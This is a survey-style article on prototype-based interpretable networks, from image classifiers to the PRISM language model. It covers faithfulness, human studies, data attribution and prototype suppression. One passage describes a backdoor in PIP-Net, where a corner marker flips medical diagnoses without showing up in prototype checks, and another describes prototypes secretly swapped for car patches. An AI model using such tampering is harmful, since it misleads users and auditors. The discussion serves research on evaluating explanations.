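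But the flows didn't always separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs well. AUROC was close to 100% for flows trained on faces or house numbers, but only 73% for a flow trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers. MGProto reached 94.38% on that pair, but its encoder was trained on CIFAR-10 itself and it doesn't use a flow, so we can't tell from these results which difference helped. Prototypes aren't necessary for a good result on this pair, since the Mahalanobis method, an older distance-based detector, scored 97.80% in Wang and colleagues' comparison. On Places365, however, the Mahalanobis method scored only 69.56%, while MGProto scored 91.38%.

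Unlike pixels, features can also omit whatever makes an input unusual, and then no density over them can recover it. Suppose an encoder for the line kept only the last digit of each position. The training examples would stay where they are, but an unfamiliar input at 31 would land on 1, in the middle of class A's larger clump, and pass any reasonable threshold.

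## Whether the prototype shown is what the network responds to

The encoder that keeps only the last digit of each position would also mislead its users. It gives an input at 31 the same encoding as a class A prototype at 1, so the network reports a perfect match and displays the training example at 1. The decision does rest on that match, but the picture doesn't show that only the last digit counted, and a user may credit the match to some other property the two inputs share.

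An explanation based on prototypes therefore raises three separate questions.

- Does the decision use the prototype?
- Does the displayed image or patch show what the prototype responds to?
- Do people understand the picture in the way the network uses it?

A network can be designed so that its decisions must use the prototypes. In ProtoPNet, for example, the class scores depend only on the similarities to the prototypes. But the picture shown for a prototype may not show people what the network responds to, because the network measures similarity in latent space. The encoder that defines this space is an ordinary neural network, and nothing in its training requires it to rely on properties that people notice.

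### Noise and compression

In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue that ProtoPNet's explanations make sense only if the network rates two patches as similar exactly when a person would. They tested both directions of this condition on bird photographs.

In one experiment, researchers made a prototype match a part it doesn't resemble. They took a correctly classified photograph and one of its best-matching prototypes, such as a bird's head. In 40 small steps, they adjusted the photograph's pixels to make the prototype more similar to another part of the bird, such as the stomach, and less similar to the head. No colour value could change by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is too little for people to see. In the published examples, the network then matched the head prototype to the stomach with a high score and still named the right species.

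Hoffmann and colleagues tried this on the five best-matching prototypes in each of 200 photographs. They moved at least one of the five in 99.5% of the photographs with a ResNet18 encoder and in 93.0% with ResNet34. Training the networks on photographs with similar noise cut these rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but it also lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs from 75.8% to 56.3% for ResNet18 and from 79.6% to 58.8% for ResNet34.

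Noise like this must be crafted for each image, so we can infer little about ordinary photographs from the experiment. The other experiment used a disturbance that occurs in real data collections. Hoffmann and colleagues applied strong JPEG compression to the training photographs of 100 randomly chosen species and left the other 100 unchanged. When they compressed the test photographs of the same species, three networks were right 80% to 82% of the time. When they left all the test photographs uncompressed, accuracy fell to 45% to 50%. If accuracy on the 100 unaffected species stayed near 80%, it must have fallen to roughly 10% to 20% on the others.

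The networks had evidently learned to treat traces of compression as a sign of certain species. Prototype scores for these species dropped sharply for the same photograph without compression, even though the two versions look almost identical to a person. If a prototype showed a striped wing, a viewer would assume that the stripes mattered. The displayed patch does contain the compression traces that the network responds to, but a viewer would be unlikely to look for them.

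Compressing a random half of the training images, regardless of species, removed most of the problem. Accuracy on the two test sets then differed by less than two percentage points, and the similarity scores became steadier, though not completely steady. But developers can do this only for disturbances they anticipate. Hoffmann and colleagues worry most about medical images, where differences between scanners could have the same effect as compression, and a strange match is harder to spot than a head matched to a stomach.

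### Where the match is

The display can also highlight the wrong part of the image. When ProtoPNet enlarges its similarity map to fit a photograph 224 pixels wide, each cell covers a 32-by-32-pixel square. But the encoder computes each cell from a much larger area, so a high score in a cell over the wing may partly come from the head. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) point out that the enlargement relies on the assumption that the encoder preserves the positions of features.

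Prototypical relevance propagation traces a similarity score backwards through the encoder and gives every pixel a share of it. A test of the resulting heat maps draws a box around the most relevant 5% of pixels and adds noise everywhere else. If the box contains everything the prototype responds to, the similarity score should not change. A fall from 4 to 3, for example, is a 25% change and shows that pixels outside the box can affect the score.

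On birds, the heat maps were most reliable for PIP-Net. ProtoPNet's prototypes depended on wider regions than the maps highlighted, and the maps were even less reliable for ProtoPool, whose classes share prototypes. Schlinge and colleagues conclude that the method works better when the encoder already keeps different parts of the object separate. Better heat maps can therefore solve only part of the problem, because a small box cannot correctly show a prototype that responds to half the bird.

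### What people conclude from the pictures

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reported the first large human study of prototype networks, with 950 online participants, 50 for each of 19 tests. Participants were not told the species names, so they had to rely on the explanations.

In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. They usually believed it, even when it was wrong. With ProtoPNet, they believed 73.2% of the correct predictions and 53.6% of the wrong ones. With ProtoTree, they believed 66.0% and 62.8%.

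In another task, participants saw explanations for four possible species and had to pick the correct species. They succeeded 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree, compared with 25% for guessing. These tests used only photographs that the network had classified correctly, so they don't show whether the explanations help people catch mistakes.

Kim and colleagues also compared human similarity ratings with the networks' own scores. For ProtoTree the correlation was 0.06, so the two were practically unrelated. For ProtoPNet they report correlations of −0.25 and −0.52 in the two tasks, where a negative value apparently means agreement. These correlations were not statistically significant, which they interpret as a gap between human and network similarity. But their significance levels match a comparison of only ten data points, and with so few, even a fairly strong correlation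 could fail to reach significance. The evidence of a gap is therefore much better for ProtoTree.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises the study for asking participants to give finely graded ratings of vague qualities, which people do inconsistently. Participants also saw the prototypes sorted by class and without the similarity scores on which the network's decision depends. Kim and colleagues had simplified the explanations after pilot studies. For ProtoTree, they showed the network's earlier decisions and asked participants to make only the last two, because the full tree had overwhelmed people. A trained user might learn more from the complete explanation, but it would take more effort to read.

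How the explanations are presented probably matters a great deal. In the later study by Ma and colleagues, people shown ProtoPNet's explanations chose between two species at about chance level, while participants in the earlier study did far better than chance with four.

Participants wanted explanations even though the explanations helped them only moderately. Across all the methods tested, they said a model without explanations would need to be 6.2 points more accurate before they would prefer it for a low-risk task, and 10.9 points more accurate for a high-risk one.

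### A bird classifier with car prototypes

*Birds look like cars* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) tested whether the prototypes need to resemble the objects at all. It used ProtoViT, a part-prototype network built on a vision transformer. Like ProtoPNet, ProtoViT replaces its prototypes with the encodings of training patches. Baniecki and Biecek trained it on birds, then replaced each prototype with the most similar patch they could find in photographs of cars and readjusted the final weights. They repeated the replacement with patches from 2,044 photographs of 13 bird species that were missing from the training data. The table shows accuracy on the usual 200 species.

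| Encoder | Prototypes from the training birds | From other bird species | From cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |

With the two larger encoders, a classifier that compares birds with car parts loses only 1.5 to 2.5 points. In one example, it recognises a least auklet mainly because the bird's eye resembles a headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4. The encoder was pretrained on ImageNet and then trained further only on birds, so nothing in the further training pushed headlights away from eyes in latent space.

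Every prototype in this network is the exact encoding of a real patch, and the network does use the prototypes in its decisions. The guarantee that comes with replacement therefore holds, but the pictures are of little help. Viewers may still find them convincing, because people who look for a resemblance tend to find one. Baniecki and Biecek could match black wings with black car doors, and an orange patch on a bird with an orange patch on a car. They call this confirmation bias and argue that it affects viewers just as much when the prototypes show the right birds.

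They conclude that prototype networks are not interpretable by design, but the experiment shows only that neither high accuracy nor a high similarity score is evidence that the pictures are meaningful. It doesn't show that ordinary prototypes are misleading, because someone with full control of the network chose the car patches on purpose, whereas normal training takes patches from the correct class. The prototypes from other bird species are perhaps more worrying than the cars, since few users would notice anything wrong with them.

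PIP-Net has no replacement step, so this manipulation doesn't apply to it. Baniecki and Biecek trained PIP-Net to change its diagnosis whenever a small marker appeared in the corner of a skin photograph or an X-ray. The attack worked on about 75% to 97% of the marked images, depending on the encoder and the data, and the highlighted regions often did not include the marker. Checking the prototypes in advance can't reveal such tampering, because the images used to display them contain no marker. Baniecki and Biecek recommend networks with named concepts for sensitive uses, but they did not try attacking any.

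### Measuring the quality of prototypes

Human studies are slow, so researchers increasingly score prototypes automatically, using images in which people have labelled the parts. Papers define the measures differently. Wang and colleagues measured MGProto's consistency, which is whether a prototype keeps to the same part across images, and its stability, which is whether it still does so when noise is added.

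- Purity is similar to consistency but considers only the training patches closest to the prototype, usually ten. It is high if they all show the same part.
- Coverage is high if most prototypes match a labelled part and most parts have a prototype.
- Diversity is high if the prototypes occupy different regions and are spread evenly over the parts.

*Diverse by Design* introduced the last two. It assigns a prototype to a part if the region where the prototype is active covers at least 20% of the part. Precision is the share of prototypes with at least one part, recall is the share of parts with at least one prototype, and

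coverage = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

diversity = 1 − (redundancy + imbalance)/2

Redundancy is the overlap between prototypes assigned to the same part. Imbalance is the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, applied to the number of prototypes per part. Suppose eight of ten prototypes each match a part, and together they match six of the 15 labelled parts. Precision is then 0.8, recall is 0.4 and coverage is 0.53. If redundancy is 0.5 and imbalance is 0.7, diversity is 0.4.

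Schlinge and colleagues made the broadest recent comparison, applying 22 measures to three networks on four datasets. The table gives some of their results for birds. They count a prototype as active if its score is more than a tenth of the highest score in the image.

| Network | Accuracy | Prototypes in use | Active in an average image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 70.2% | 2,000 | 1,348 |
| ProtoPool | 67.3% | 205 | 168 |
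| PIP-Net | 74.0% | 858 | 68 |

PIP-Net did best on most measures. It is trained to activate the same prototype on two altered copies of a patch, and the scores in each grid cell must add up to 1, so one prototype tends to dominate. As expected from this training, it was the most robust to a mixture of mild changes in colour, noise, blur and compression. ProtoPNet's prototypes mostly captured simple colours and shapes. Removing the prototypes that its own rule identifies as background lowered accuracy by about a point and did not noticeably shift the rest towards the bird.

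Consistency was low for all three networks, and Schlinge and colleagues conclude that a typical prototype responds to several parts. Their formula may exaggerate this, because it averages, over the parts, how often each part falls inside the prototype's box. If the average includes all 15 parts, a prototype that always picks out only the beak scores 1/15, or 7%, while one whose box always covers the whole bird scores 100%. The example pictures are better evidence for the conclusion, since the same prototype often highlights different things in a test image and in its closest training image. All three networks were also less accurate than in their original studies, partly because of a coarser grid in the case of PIP-Net.

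*Diverse by Design* tries to prevent such faults through the architecture. Its network, DAPL, has ten attention heads, each of which produces its own version of the grid. Every class has ten prototypes, and each prototype uses the output of only one head. An optional penalty discourages prototypes from responding to the background, but it requires an outline of the bird in every training image.

| Network | Accuracy | Coverage | Diversity |
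|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 76.1% | 0.443 | 0.152 |
| ProtoPShare, which merges similar prototypes | 74.4% | 0.594 | 0.184 |
| PixPNet, which ties prototypes to definite pixels | 76.7% | 0.250 | 0.450 |
| DAPL | 81.6% | 0.589 | 0.277 |
| DAPL with the background penalty | 81.7% | 0.596 | 0.427 |

DAPL with the penalty has the best combination of the three scores, but more than half of its gain in diversity over ProtoPNet comes from the penalty rather than the separate heads. Accuracy was highest when the penalty allowed 20% to 25% of a prototype's activity to fall outside the bird, perhaps because stricter limits cut off the bird's edges.

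All these measures use a heat map or box to locate a prototype's response, so an error in the heat map or box can make them wrong. They also record which part a prototype responds to, but not which property of that part, so a prototype that detects traces of image compression on the wing could have perfect consistency and purity. The bird classifier with car prototypes might also score well, because consistency and coverage depend on where a prototype responds in photographs of birds, not on the picture displayed for it.

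### How many prototypes fix a prediction

A user who understands every picture still needs to know how many to look at. In the first section's penguin example, two birds with the same best match belonged to different species. Soria and colleagues therefore define an abductive latent explanation as a set of facts about an image's latent points that guarantees the class, meaning that every image for which the facts hold gets the same prediction. The explanation is minimal if dropping any fact removes this guarantee.

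The simplest kind lists the highest similarity scores, so every unlisted prototype must score between zero and the lowest listed score. To check the guarantee, one gives each unlisted prototype whichever of these two limits most favours a rival class. If the predicted class still beats every rival, the list is sufficient. Otherwise, the list also needs the next-highest score.

For the royal penguin, the first list contains only the royal beak, with a score of 8. In the worst case, the three prototypes that favour the emperor also score 8 and the royal crests score 0. The emperor then wins by 216 to 120, so the list fails. The next-highest score is 3, for the emperor's yellow neck patch, and adding it limits the other three prototypes to 3 at most. The worst case is then 81 for the emperor and 95 for the royal, so two facts are enough. The second fact is evidence for the wrong species, but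 it belongs in the explanation because it limits the remaining scores.

Soria and colleagues calculated such lists for ProtoPNets trained on seven datasets with ten prototypes per class.

| Data | Prototypes at the start | Needed for a correct prediction | Needed for a wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digits | 100 | 8.8 | no wrong predictions sampled |
| Stanford Cars | 1,960 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
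| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
| Oxford Pets | 370 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| Oxford Flowers | 1,020 | 193.6 | 525.5 |
| Birds | 2,000 | 217.0 | 352.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,000 | 867.6 | 940.8 |

A ProtoPNet explanation traditionally shows about ten prototypes, and Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all such explanations are misleading. The averages don't quite establish that. The average for cars is 12.3, so ten prototypes may well be enough for many correct predictions. The guarantee also covers every combination of scores within the limits, including some that no photograph could produce, so a shorter list might guarantee the prediction for all real images. But for birds, the gap between 10 and 217 is so large that the usual explanation is clearly incomplete. Wrong predictions need longer lists, so a long list could be a warning that the prediction is wrong.

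Another kind of explanation lists distances between single grid cells and prototypes. Each distance limits the others through the triangle inequality. On the line, a cell one unit away from a prototype at 1 must be between three and five units away from a prototype at 5. On CIFAR-10, where the grid has a single cell, an explanation needed an average of 8.7 distances, compared with 41.4 scores. On birds, a correct prediction needed 671 distances. A wrong one needed all 98,000, one for every pair of a cell and a prototype, and a list of every distance doesn't explain the prediction.

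These limits assumed that similarity depends on ordinary distance. Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond L2*, extended them to other designs.

- Cosine similarity doesn't obey the triangle inequality, but the angles behind it do, so the method works with angles.
- In PIP-Net, the scores in a cell add up to 1. If one prototype scores 0.7, all the others together have only 0.3 left.
- For a Gaussian prototype with the same spread in every direction, the height of the curve gives the distance from the centre. The method limits the distances and then converts them back into heights.

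The next table shows how many of the highest scores were needed on average. TesNet uses cosine similarity.

| Network | Flowers | Pets | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 199 | 99 | 314 |
| PIP-Net | 135 | 131 | 18 |
| TesNet | 295 | about 16 | 58 |
| ProtoPNet with Gaussian prototypes | 257 | 63 | 95 |

The figure for TesNet on pets assumes ten prototypes per class, of which it needed 4.4%. PIP-Net allows another method because most of its weights are zero and none are negative. Listing every prototype with a nonzero weight for the predicted class gives that class's exact score, so the explanation then only has to bound the scores of the other classes. This shortened the lists to 103 prototypes for flowers and 30 for pets.

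No design is best in every case, and the number of prototypes needed varies widely between images. PIP-Net needs an average of 18 on the bird data, with a standard deviation of 38, so most images probably need fewer than 18 and a few need very many. The versions based on angles and Gaussian distances did not finish in the time allowed on the bird data, so only the lists of scores are left for networks of that size.

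The length of an abductive explanation also depends on how the network combines its evidence. xDNN gives an image the class of its single most similar prototype, so naming that prototype and its score always fixes the prediction. ProtoPNet adds up evidence from hundreds of prototypes, and many weak matches can outweigh a strong one. A short explanation with a guarantee is therefore easiest to get from a network that uses only its best matches. But the guarantee covers only the scores, so the networks that relied on compression would also have had valid abductive explanations, even though the pictures in them would have shown wings and heads.

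## Prototypes in language models

ProtoPNet has ten prototypes for each of 200 bird species and picks one species per photograph. Giving every possible output its own ten prototypes would be impractical in a language model, which chooses among tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) at every position in a text. PRISM, which Ley and colleagues introduced in July 2026, uses one set of prototypes for all tokens. Each prototype stands for a recurring kind of context, such as the words leading up to a year, and raises the scores of the tokens that tend to come next.

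### How PRISM scores the next token

PRISM's encoder is a transformer, the standard network for language models. At each position, it turns the preceding text into a latent point z. PRISM then splits z into parts before computing the token scores, whereas an ordinary language model computes them directly from z.

1. It computes the cosine similarity between z and every prototype, and replaces negative values with zero.
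2. It keeps only the highest values, 16 in most of the small experiments. These are the activations, and all other prototypes are inactive.
3. It multiplies each active prototype by its activation and adds up the results, which gives an approximation of z.
4. It subtracts this approximation from z. The difference is the residual.
5. The output layer, a matrix W, turns each part into token scores:

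scores = W × residual + Σ activationᵢ × (W × prototypeᵢ)

The last step converts the scores into probabilities. W × prototypeᵢ is the same in every context, so a user can list the tokens that each prototype favours and reuse the list in every context. Only the activation changes from one position to the next.

In an example with a two-dimensional latent space, z is (4, 3) and the active prototypes are A = (5, 0) and B = (0, 4). Their activations are 0.8 and 0.6, so the approximation is (4, 2.4) and the residual is (0, 0.6). The output layer scores "help" as the sum of the two coordinates and "bit" as twice the second.

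| Token | From A | From B | From the residual | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| help | 4 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 7 |
| bit | 0 | 4.8 | 1.2 | 6 |

"Help" leads by 1, which makes it about 2.7 times as probable as "bit". The table shows that the lead comes from A, since B and the residual both favour "bit".

If B were at (0, 5) instead, its contributions would rise to 3 and 6 and the residual would be zero, but the totals would still be 7 and 6. The prototypes and the residual always add up to z, so PRISM's scores equal those an ordinary output layer would compute from the same z. The prototypes can still influence a prediction, because training adjusts the encoder so that a few prototypes can approximate z well, and because a user can change an activation afterwards while holding the residual fixed.

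### "A little ..."

Ley and colleagues illustrate the split with a 124-million-parameter model trained on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. In the example, Timmy has learned that a broken thing "can be fixed with a little", and the model must predict the next word. It gives high probabilities to "help", "bit", "glue", "love" and "patience". Sixteen prototypes are active, and the researchers describe four of them.

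| Prototype | Apparent meaning | Tokens it supports |
|---|---|---|
| P605 | Set phrases such as "a little bit" | bit |
| P76 | Practical action | help, work, fix |
| P884 | Repair in a more abstract sense | love, care, kindness, effort, creativity |
| P497 | Social support | help, love, patience |

"Help" gets most of its score from P76 and P497, and "bit" from P605. For each prototype, PRISM also retrieves passages from the training data where the prototype is highly active. The passages for P884 are about care and love, effort, and creativity.

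This is more informative than a list of probabilities because it shows that "bit" and "love" are plausible for different reasons. But the meanings are people's interpretations, as with the penguin prototypes in the first section. None of the four descriptions explains "glue", and the display combines the other 12 prototypes and the residual into one column.

To measure how much the residual matters, Ley and colleagues removed the prototypes and the residual separately and recorded the loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual next token. Removing the prototypes raised the loss from 1.25 to 9.33, most of the way to the 10.8 of random guessing, while removing the residual raised it to 1.89. The prototypes account for most of the prediction, but the increase of 0.64 from removing the residual means the typical probability of the correct token falls by almost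 half.

### What the clustering losses do

Two training losses tie PRISM's prototypes to data. These are R1 and R2 from Li and colleagues, but with cosine similarity instead of squared distance and text positions instead of images. A third loss keeps the residual small. Ley and colleagues report R1 as "coverage", which is each prototype's highest cosine similarity to the latent point of any real text position, averaged over the prototypes.

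The TinyStories model was trained with different strengths of clustering. The last column gives the rank of the correct token among the tokens each active prototype favours, averaged across prototypes with more weight on those that contributed most. A low rank means that the prototypes behind a prediction are specific to it.

| Clustering | Coverage | Loss | Rank of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
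| None | 0.179 | 1.2435 | 61.6 |
| Mild | 0.942 | 1.2448 | 12.8 |
| Standard | 0.987 | 1.2513 | 15.4 |
| Strong | 0.997 | 1.2734 | 11.7 |

A cosine of 0.179 corresponds to an angle of about 80°, so without clustering a typical prototype is almost perpendicular to every real latent point. With clustering, the cosine is 0.987 and the angle is about 9°. Clustering increases the loss by 0.0078, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token by less than 1%.

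Clustering also makes the prototypes easier to read. For a sentence about a girl who made a big, yummy cake, the top prototype favours "tiger", "gorilla" and "child" without clustering, and "cake", "pastry" and "batter" with standard clustering.

Activating fewer prototypes shortens the explanation but leaves more to the residual. With eight active prototypes, the average rank improves to 5.3, but removing the residual raises the loss by 0.95. With 64, the average rank is 43.1, and removing the residual raises the loss by only 0.20.

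PRISM has no replacement step, so a prototype is never exactly the encoding of a real passage. The mismatch is small at an angle of 9°, but R1 requires only one close neighbour per prototype, so high coverage doesn't show that the other retrieved passages are equally close or that they have anything in common.

### Adding prototypes to a finished model

Ley and colleagues tested whether PRISM has to learn its prototypes from the start by adding 1,024 prototypes to an ordinary TinyStories model that was already trained. They froze the transformer and trained the prototypes and the output layer, in some runs with a small adapter between the transformer and the prototypes. Coverage reached at most 0.473, which corresponds to an angle of about 62°. The prototypes supplied 60% to 72% of the positive support for the correct token, compared with 94% in a PRISM model trained from scratch.

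The coverage figure is weak evidence for the conclusion that a finished model allows only a partial prototype structure, because replacement would immediately raise coverage on the training data to 1. The low coverage must come partly from the training procedure, for instance from how strongly it weighted the clustering losses. A fairer test would place the prototypes at cluster centres of the finished model's latent points, then measure the residual.

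There is better evidence that training from scratch changes the encoder. Ley and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, which approximate a latent point using a few active features, on three models and fed the approximations back into each model. The loss rose by 0.470 in the ordinary model, 0.332 in a PRISM model without clustering and 0.262 in the full PRISM model. PRISM's latent points are therefore easier to approximate with a few features, even when those features are not PRISM's own prototypes.

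### Larger models

Ley and colleagues also trained PRISM models with up to 1.6 billion parameters and compared them with ordinary transformers of the same size. The table shows average accuracy on seven multiple-choice tests and perplexity (the exponential of the loss; lower is better). Every model in the table was trained on 10 billion tokens.

| Parameters and data | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, PRISM | Perplexity, ordinary | Perplexity, PRISM |
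|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124M, educational web pages | 44.23% | 42.91% | 21.45 | 23.56 |
| 350M, educational web pages | 46.20% | 44.88% | 17.83 | 20.22 |
| 760M, educational web pages | 47.35% | 45.22% | 16.18 | 18.38 |
| 1.6B, educational web pages | 48.89% | 48.95% | 15.24 | 15.96 |
| 1.6B, web pages, code and science | 49.67% | 47.32% | 15.50 | 17.90 |

PRISM's average score is within 2.5 points of the ordinary model's in every row and matches it in one. But the averages make the models look closer than they are, because some of the tests are too hard for models of this size. On WinoGrande, where guessing would score 50%, every model scored between about 50% and 54%. On HellaSwag, where the models do much better than chance, PRISM scored 40.3% in the last row and the ordinary model scored 45.2%.

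Prototypes raise perplexity by 5% to 15%. On the mixed data, PRISM needed 50 billion tokens to reach an accuracy of 49.75% and a perplexity of 15.26, slightly better than the ordinary model after 10 billion. The extra computation per token is small by comparison. At the 1.6-billion-parameter scale, PRISM has 1.7% more parameters than the ordinary model and trains at 97% of its speed.

Coverage stayed between 0.94 and 0.997 in all these models, but the three smaller ones activate 256 prototypes at a time, which is far too many for a person to read. Only the 1.6-billion-parameter models activate 32.

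### Tracing a prediction to training data

Retrieving similar passages doesn't show that they caused a prediction. Training data attribution tries to identify the examples that did. The most direct method is to remove an example, retrain the model and see what changes, but nobody can afford to repeat this for every example. Influence functions estimate the outcome instead. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the usual formula:

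influence = (gradient for the prediction)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × (gradient for the training example)

A gradient lists how the loss changes when each parameter changes slightly. H is the Hessian, a table of how the training loss curves along each parameter and how the parameters interact. The formula uses its inverse because an example moves the model farther in directions where the loss is nearly flat. A model with 1.6 billion parameters has a Hessian with about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ entries, so every practical method approximates it.

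The size of the resulting error depends on the Hessian's condition number, the ratio of its strongest curvature to its weakest. Suppose a model has two parameters that interact, each with a curvature of 1. A training example pushes on the first parameter with a force of 1.

| Interaction | Condition number | True response | Estimate that ignores the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.01 and −0.10 | 1 and 0 |
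| 0.99 | 199 | 50.3 and −49.7 | 1 and 0 |

The cheap estimate is nearly right when the interaction is weak and useless when it is strong.

In PRISM, prototypes interact when they are active together. If two prototypes usually appear as a pair, moving one can compensate for moving the other, so the approximation of z hardly constrains either one separately. The clustering losses hold each prototype near its own group of latent points. Ley and colleagues prove that, with the activations held fixed, the Hessian of the reconstruction and clustering losses is the sum of two parts. The first is a table of "co-usage", which records how strongly each pair of prototypes is active together. The second has a separate block for each prototype, and the clustering losses contribute only to these blocks. Stronger clustering therefore makes the interactions smaller relative to each prototype's own curvature.

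Measurements on TinyStories fit this account. With 4,096 prototypes, the most-used 5% accounted for 94.6% of co-usage without clustering and 65.1% with strong clustering. The condition number of the scaled co-usage table fell from 62 million to 456.

Some prototypes are still active in very many contexts. In a clustered model with 1,024 prototypes, 73% of random pairs of positions share at least one of their 16 active prototypes. If all prototypes were equally common and independent, the figure would be about 22%.

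The proof also leaves out the next-token loss, which is the quantity being attributed. The proof therefore makes low-compute attribution in PRISM plausible but does not guarantee accurate results.

### Speed and accuracy of the tracing

PRISM's influence scores account only for changes to the prototypes, not the rest of the network. For every position in the training data, PRISM stores a short record of the active prototypes, their activations, the actual next token and a summary of the model's prediction. Tracing a new prediction takes only simple arithmetic on these records. On the same 20-gigabyte graphics processor, this was 470 times faster than EK-FAC, an established approximation for whole models. Without the stored records, PRISM was only about twice as fast, so the speed-up comes almost entirely from preparing them in advance. This is practical because each record involves few prototypes.

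Among the scores that account for curvature, those that needed the least computation recovered about 80% of the training sequences that the full calculation in prototype space ranked in its top 5%. PRISM's rankings also overlapped substantially with those of EK-FAC. These tests covered only five contexts in the 124-million-parameter TinyStories model. Both tests compare one estimate with another, and Ley and colleagues describe EK-FAC as a reference rather than the truth.

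One benchmark suggests that EK-FAC is only a moderately accurate reference. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on invented facts, so it could have learned each fact only from certain documents. When each fact appeared in one document, EK-FAC found the right document 70% of the time. When each fact appeared in 50 documents, it found only 45% of them. A keyword search did well in both cases because the documents contained distinctive words.

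Comparing final-layer latent points, by contrast, did poorly in every setting. PRISM uses a similar comparison to choose the passages it displays for a prototype. These passages may show what the prototype responds to, but they are not good evidence of which training data led the model to make the prediction. PRISM's influence scores are better suited for this because they also depend on which token followed.

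Yu and colleagues found that influence scores give almost no weight to tokens that state a well-learned fact, because under the usual loss, a token that the model predicts with probability p has a gradient proportional to 1 − p. With a loss that removes this factor, one correct document moved from rank 582 to rank 1 out of 1,000. Combining this loss with counting only the highest-scoring tokens in each document improved recall by 35 to 72 percentage points. PRISM's influence scores probably have the same problem, since the gradients in its records also shrink when its prototypes predict a token confidently, so the same correction might help.

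Even a good estimate of influence may not identify the examples a user has in mind. Sindlinger and colleagues trained pairs of models, one with and one without the sentences that contain a particular grammatical pattern or fact, then checked whether influence functions found those sentences. The examples with high scores were relevant on average but did not always contain the pattern or fact. Influence functions also assume that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which it rarely does for neural networks.

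The decisive test is to retrain the model without the traced examples. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several recent studies reporting that influence estimates can correspond only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting data. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) checks its method against 100 GPT-2 models, each retrained on half of the data. Ley and colleagues have not yet run such a test and call it an important next step. They point out that retraining would also change the encoder, and therefore which prototypes become active, whereas PRISM's scores hold the encoder fixed.

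### Suppressing prototypes

Changing the prototypes in a trained model tests their effect more directly. Ley and colleagues tried to stop a 1.6-billion-parameter model from producing sexual content. They searched for keywords among the tokens that each prototype favours and flagged 86 of the 16,384 prototypes. They then generated 50,000 pairs of texts from prompts meant to elicit sexual content, suppressing the flagged prototypes for one text in each pair. Another language model rated each text from 0 to 2 for sexual content and for writing quality.

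With suppression, the average rating for sexual content fell from 0.668 to 0.154, while writing quality barely changed (from 1.010 to 1.003). Of the 555 texts that had the highest rating for sexual content, none kept that rating and 475 dropped to zero. The prototypes evidently have a strong effect on the output, and changing them required no further training.

"Suppression" understates what the method does, however. It subtracts five times the flagged prototypes' contribution from the scores, which pushes the text away from these topics instead of ignoring them. The subtraction also includes flagged prototypes that were not active. When the method subtracted 20 times the contribution, the writing deteriorated badly.

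The selection of prototypes was also rough. One flagged prototype favours words such as "woman", "girl", "female", "transgender" and "lesbian", so suppressing it could also affect harmless text about women or gay people. The quality rating measures fluency but not whether the text still answers the prompt, and the rewritten examples often change the subject abruptly. Of the 17,170 texts that were initially harmless, 12% had a higher rating for sexual content after suppression, perhaps by chance. The study compares suppression only with the unmodified model. Suppressing 86 random prototypes, or lowering the scores of the keywords directly, would show how much the effect depends on choosing the right prototypes.

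### Prototypes and sparse dictionary features

Researchers usually look for concepts in language models by training sparse autoencoders on a finished model. The arithmetic of these autoencoders is much like PRISM's, with a dictionary of thousands of features in place of the prototypes. PRISM differs mainly in learning its prototypes together with the language model and in using clustering losses to keep them close to real latent points. Without clustering, PRISM is ordinary dictionary learning, and its coverage of 0.179 shows that useful directions can be far from any real example.

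A prototype close to real examples is easier to illustrate but not necessarily easier to understand. A latent point reflects everything the encoder captures about a context, including its topic, grammar and style. A prototype that nearly coincides with a latent point therefore combines all of these, while a dictionary feature can represent just one. Prototypes of image patches have the same problem.

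Ley and colleagues compared prototypes with autoencoder features by fitting small corrections to a frozen 1.6-billion-parameter PRISM model. For each of four multiple-choice tests, they used labelled training questions to learn which active prototypes or autoencoder features should count for more or less.

| Test | No correction | Prototypes | Autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 41.86% | 43.24% | 43.37% |
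| OpenBookQA | 35.20% | 37.20% | 34.20% |
| ARC Challenge | 30.38% | 31.50% | 29.44% |
| ARC Easy | 54.88% | 61.27% | 56.58% |

The prototypes improved accuracy by an average of 2.7 points and the autoencoder's features by 0.3, though more than half of the prototypes' total gain came from ARC Easy. A better-trained autoencoder might have closed some of the gap, since it learned from only 10 million tokens, while the prototypes had trained with the model on 10 billion. Users can also inspect the corrections. For example, when asked what an incandescent bulb produces more of than an LED bulb, the corrected model answers "heat" instead of "white light" because the correction weakens a prototype about colour and strengthens prototypes about electricity and heat.

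Independent evidence casts doubt on sparse autoencoders. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed either the features' directions or their activation patterns at random values. These versions scored about as well as fully trained ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour. In a test with known features, three of four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of them.

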